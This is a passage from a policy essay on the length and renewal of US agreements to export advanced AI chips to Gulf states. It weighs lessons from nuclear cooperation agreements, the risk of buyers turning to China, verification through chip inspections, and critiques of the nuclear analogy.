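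Washington could answer much of this objection by promising that the operator, if it follows the rules, may use each chip for the chip's whole working life. Investors could then recover the cost of chips delivered in year five even if the agreement ended that year. Washington would give up little by promising this, because it has no reliable way to switch the chips off. A deadline for deciding on licenses would also help.

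The building and its power supply would still be at risk, since they last much longer than the chips. That is a good argument against one-year terms but a weaker one against five-year terms, because the owner would have five years of income and could look for other chips or tenants. Samsung and SK Hynix have continued to plan upgrades in China beyond their one-year authorizations, but they already had factories there, so their behavior is weak evidence of whether investors would start a new site on such terms.

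### Buyers may go elsewhere

Countries that dislike American terms on chips could turn to China, much as Egypt bought its reactors from Russia. At present they would struggle to get enough chips there. Lawfare notes that only the United States can supply advanced chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of chips that Chinese companies can make.

This may change. Egan reports that China is investing close to $100 billion in its chip industry through a state fund, and that even close American allies have called for computing power from other sources. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points to a precedent in commercial satellites, where American controls may have helped foreign competitors grow.

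Short terms could work against the United States if its bargaining power is going to decline. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think American leverage over the Gulf is probably at its highest for years to come. A supplier in that position would normally want a long agreement, because an expiry date lets the buyer ask for more once it has alternatives. By 2031 the buyer might need the agreement less than the United States does.

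The risk that a buyer will switch to Chinese chips is the strongest reason to prefer a longer term, but a 20-year agreement would not prevent this unless the buyer also promised to buy only American chips. It would mainly commit Washington to supplying technology whose risks it cannot yet judge. The better response is to keep the American commitments short and make the buyer's duties last as long as the chips. Washington can ask for those duties now, while it has the most to offer, though the buyer will probably want larger deliveries in return.

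Washington can also make its offer more attractive. IFP, a policy research group, recommends offering data centers in the customer's country, technology that protects data while a chip processes it, and help for governments that want to test American models themselves.

### Renewals may become routine

China's renewal in 2015 was hard to refuse because American companies had unfinished work, and the same could easily happen with chips. After five years, chipmakers, cloud companies and their employees would all depend on the next deliveries, and officials would be under pressure to approve them. Congress and officials might also give each renewal less attention if renewals were more frequent.

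A routine renewal still has some value if it produces evidence. The agreement could require a public report on how many chips inspectors had located, how many they could not account for, and any forbidden training they had found. It could also tie the size of future deliveries to the result. For example, if more than a small share of the chips were unaccounted for, deliveries would stay at the previous year's level until inspectors found them. Officials could then respond to a problem without ending the trade.

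That would not fully answer the objection. Officials who want the trade to continue could accept weak explanations for missing chips or waive the freeze. A short term gives them more chances to act but does not force them to.

### One buyer's terms become another's demand

Countries that buy nuclear technology compare their terms with other buyers', as South Korea did with Japan's. The United Arab Emirates has a right to terms as good as its neighbors', and it may soon invoke that right because of the proposed US-Saudi nuclear agreement. That agreement includes a path to enrichment up to 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), even though Saudi Arabia has refused to adopt the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol.

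Chips make such comparisons easier. An industry source told the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that giving each country a specific number of chips could create a "trustometer", an open ranking of how much Washington trusts each government. Short terms could make this worse, since buyers would nearly always have another country's recent renewal to cite.

Common rules would reduce the problem. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that met international standards for regulating advanced AI could import the best chips. A government that received fewer chips could then see which standard it had not met. Washington would lose some flexibility, because it could no longer reward a country for help on an unrelated subject without weakening the rule. Short terms would also help,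 since Washington could correct an overly generous agreement within five years instead of 30.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some critics think nuclear policy is a poor guide to AI altogether, and the article in AI Frontiers gives three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. No input to AI is as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers have moved advanced chips to China and better methods reduce the need for them. And the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

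Restrictions on use would be harder to write and enforce in a compute agreement than the ban on military use is in a nuclear agreement. An American inspector who finds undeclared reprocessing has good reason to suspect a weapons program, but a large training run might be for a bank, a hospital or an army. Cutting off a country's chips would harm all of them.

On the second point, Belfield argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear dual-use goods that exporting countries restrict, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Both claims can be true, because supply is concentrated now but may not stay that way. This favors an agreement that the governments revise every few years over one that assumes American control for decades.

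The third difference, that the value of AI rises by degrees, lets Washington adjust supply gradually instead of choosing between full trade and none. But it also means there is no clear point, like the separation of plutonium, at which every government would agree that a buyer had gone too far.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that many of them use the comparison in ways that don't require the technologies to be alike, such as to learn why an earlier policy failed. Researchers cited in the review conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They also conclude that other countries will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A buyer could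 reject a compute agreement that gave Washington permanent rights over its data centers for the same reason.

The three renewals are mostly useful as a guide to bargaining, since similar pressures would arise over chips. They are a much poorer guide to verification, because inspectors would have to check what people compute and copy as well as where the equipment is.
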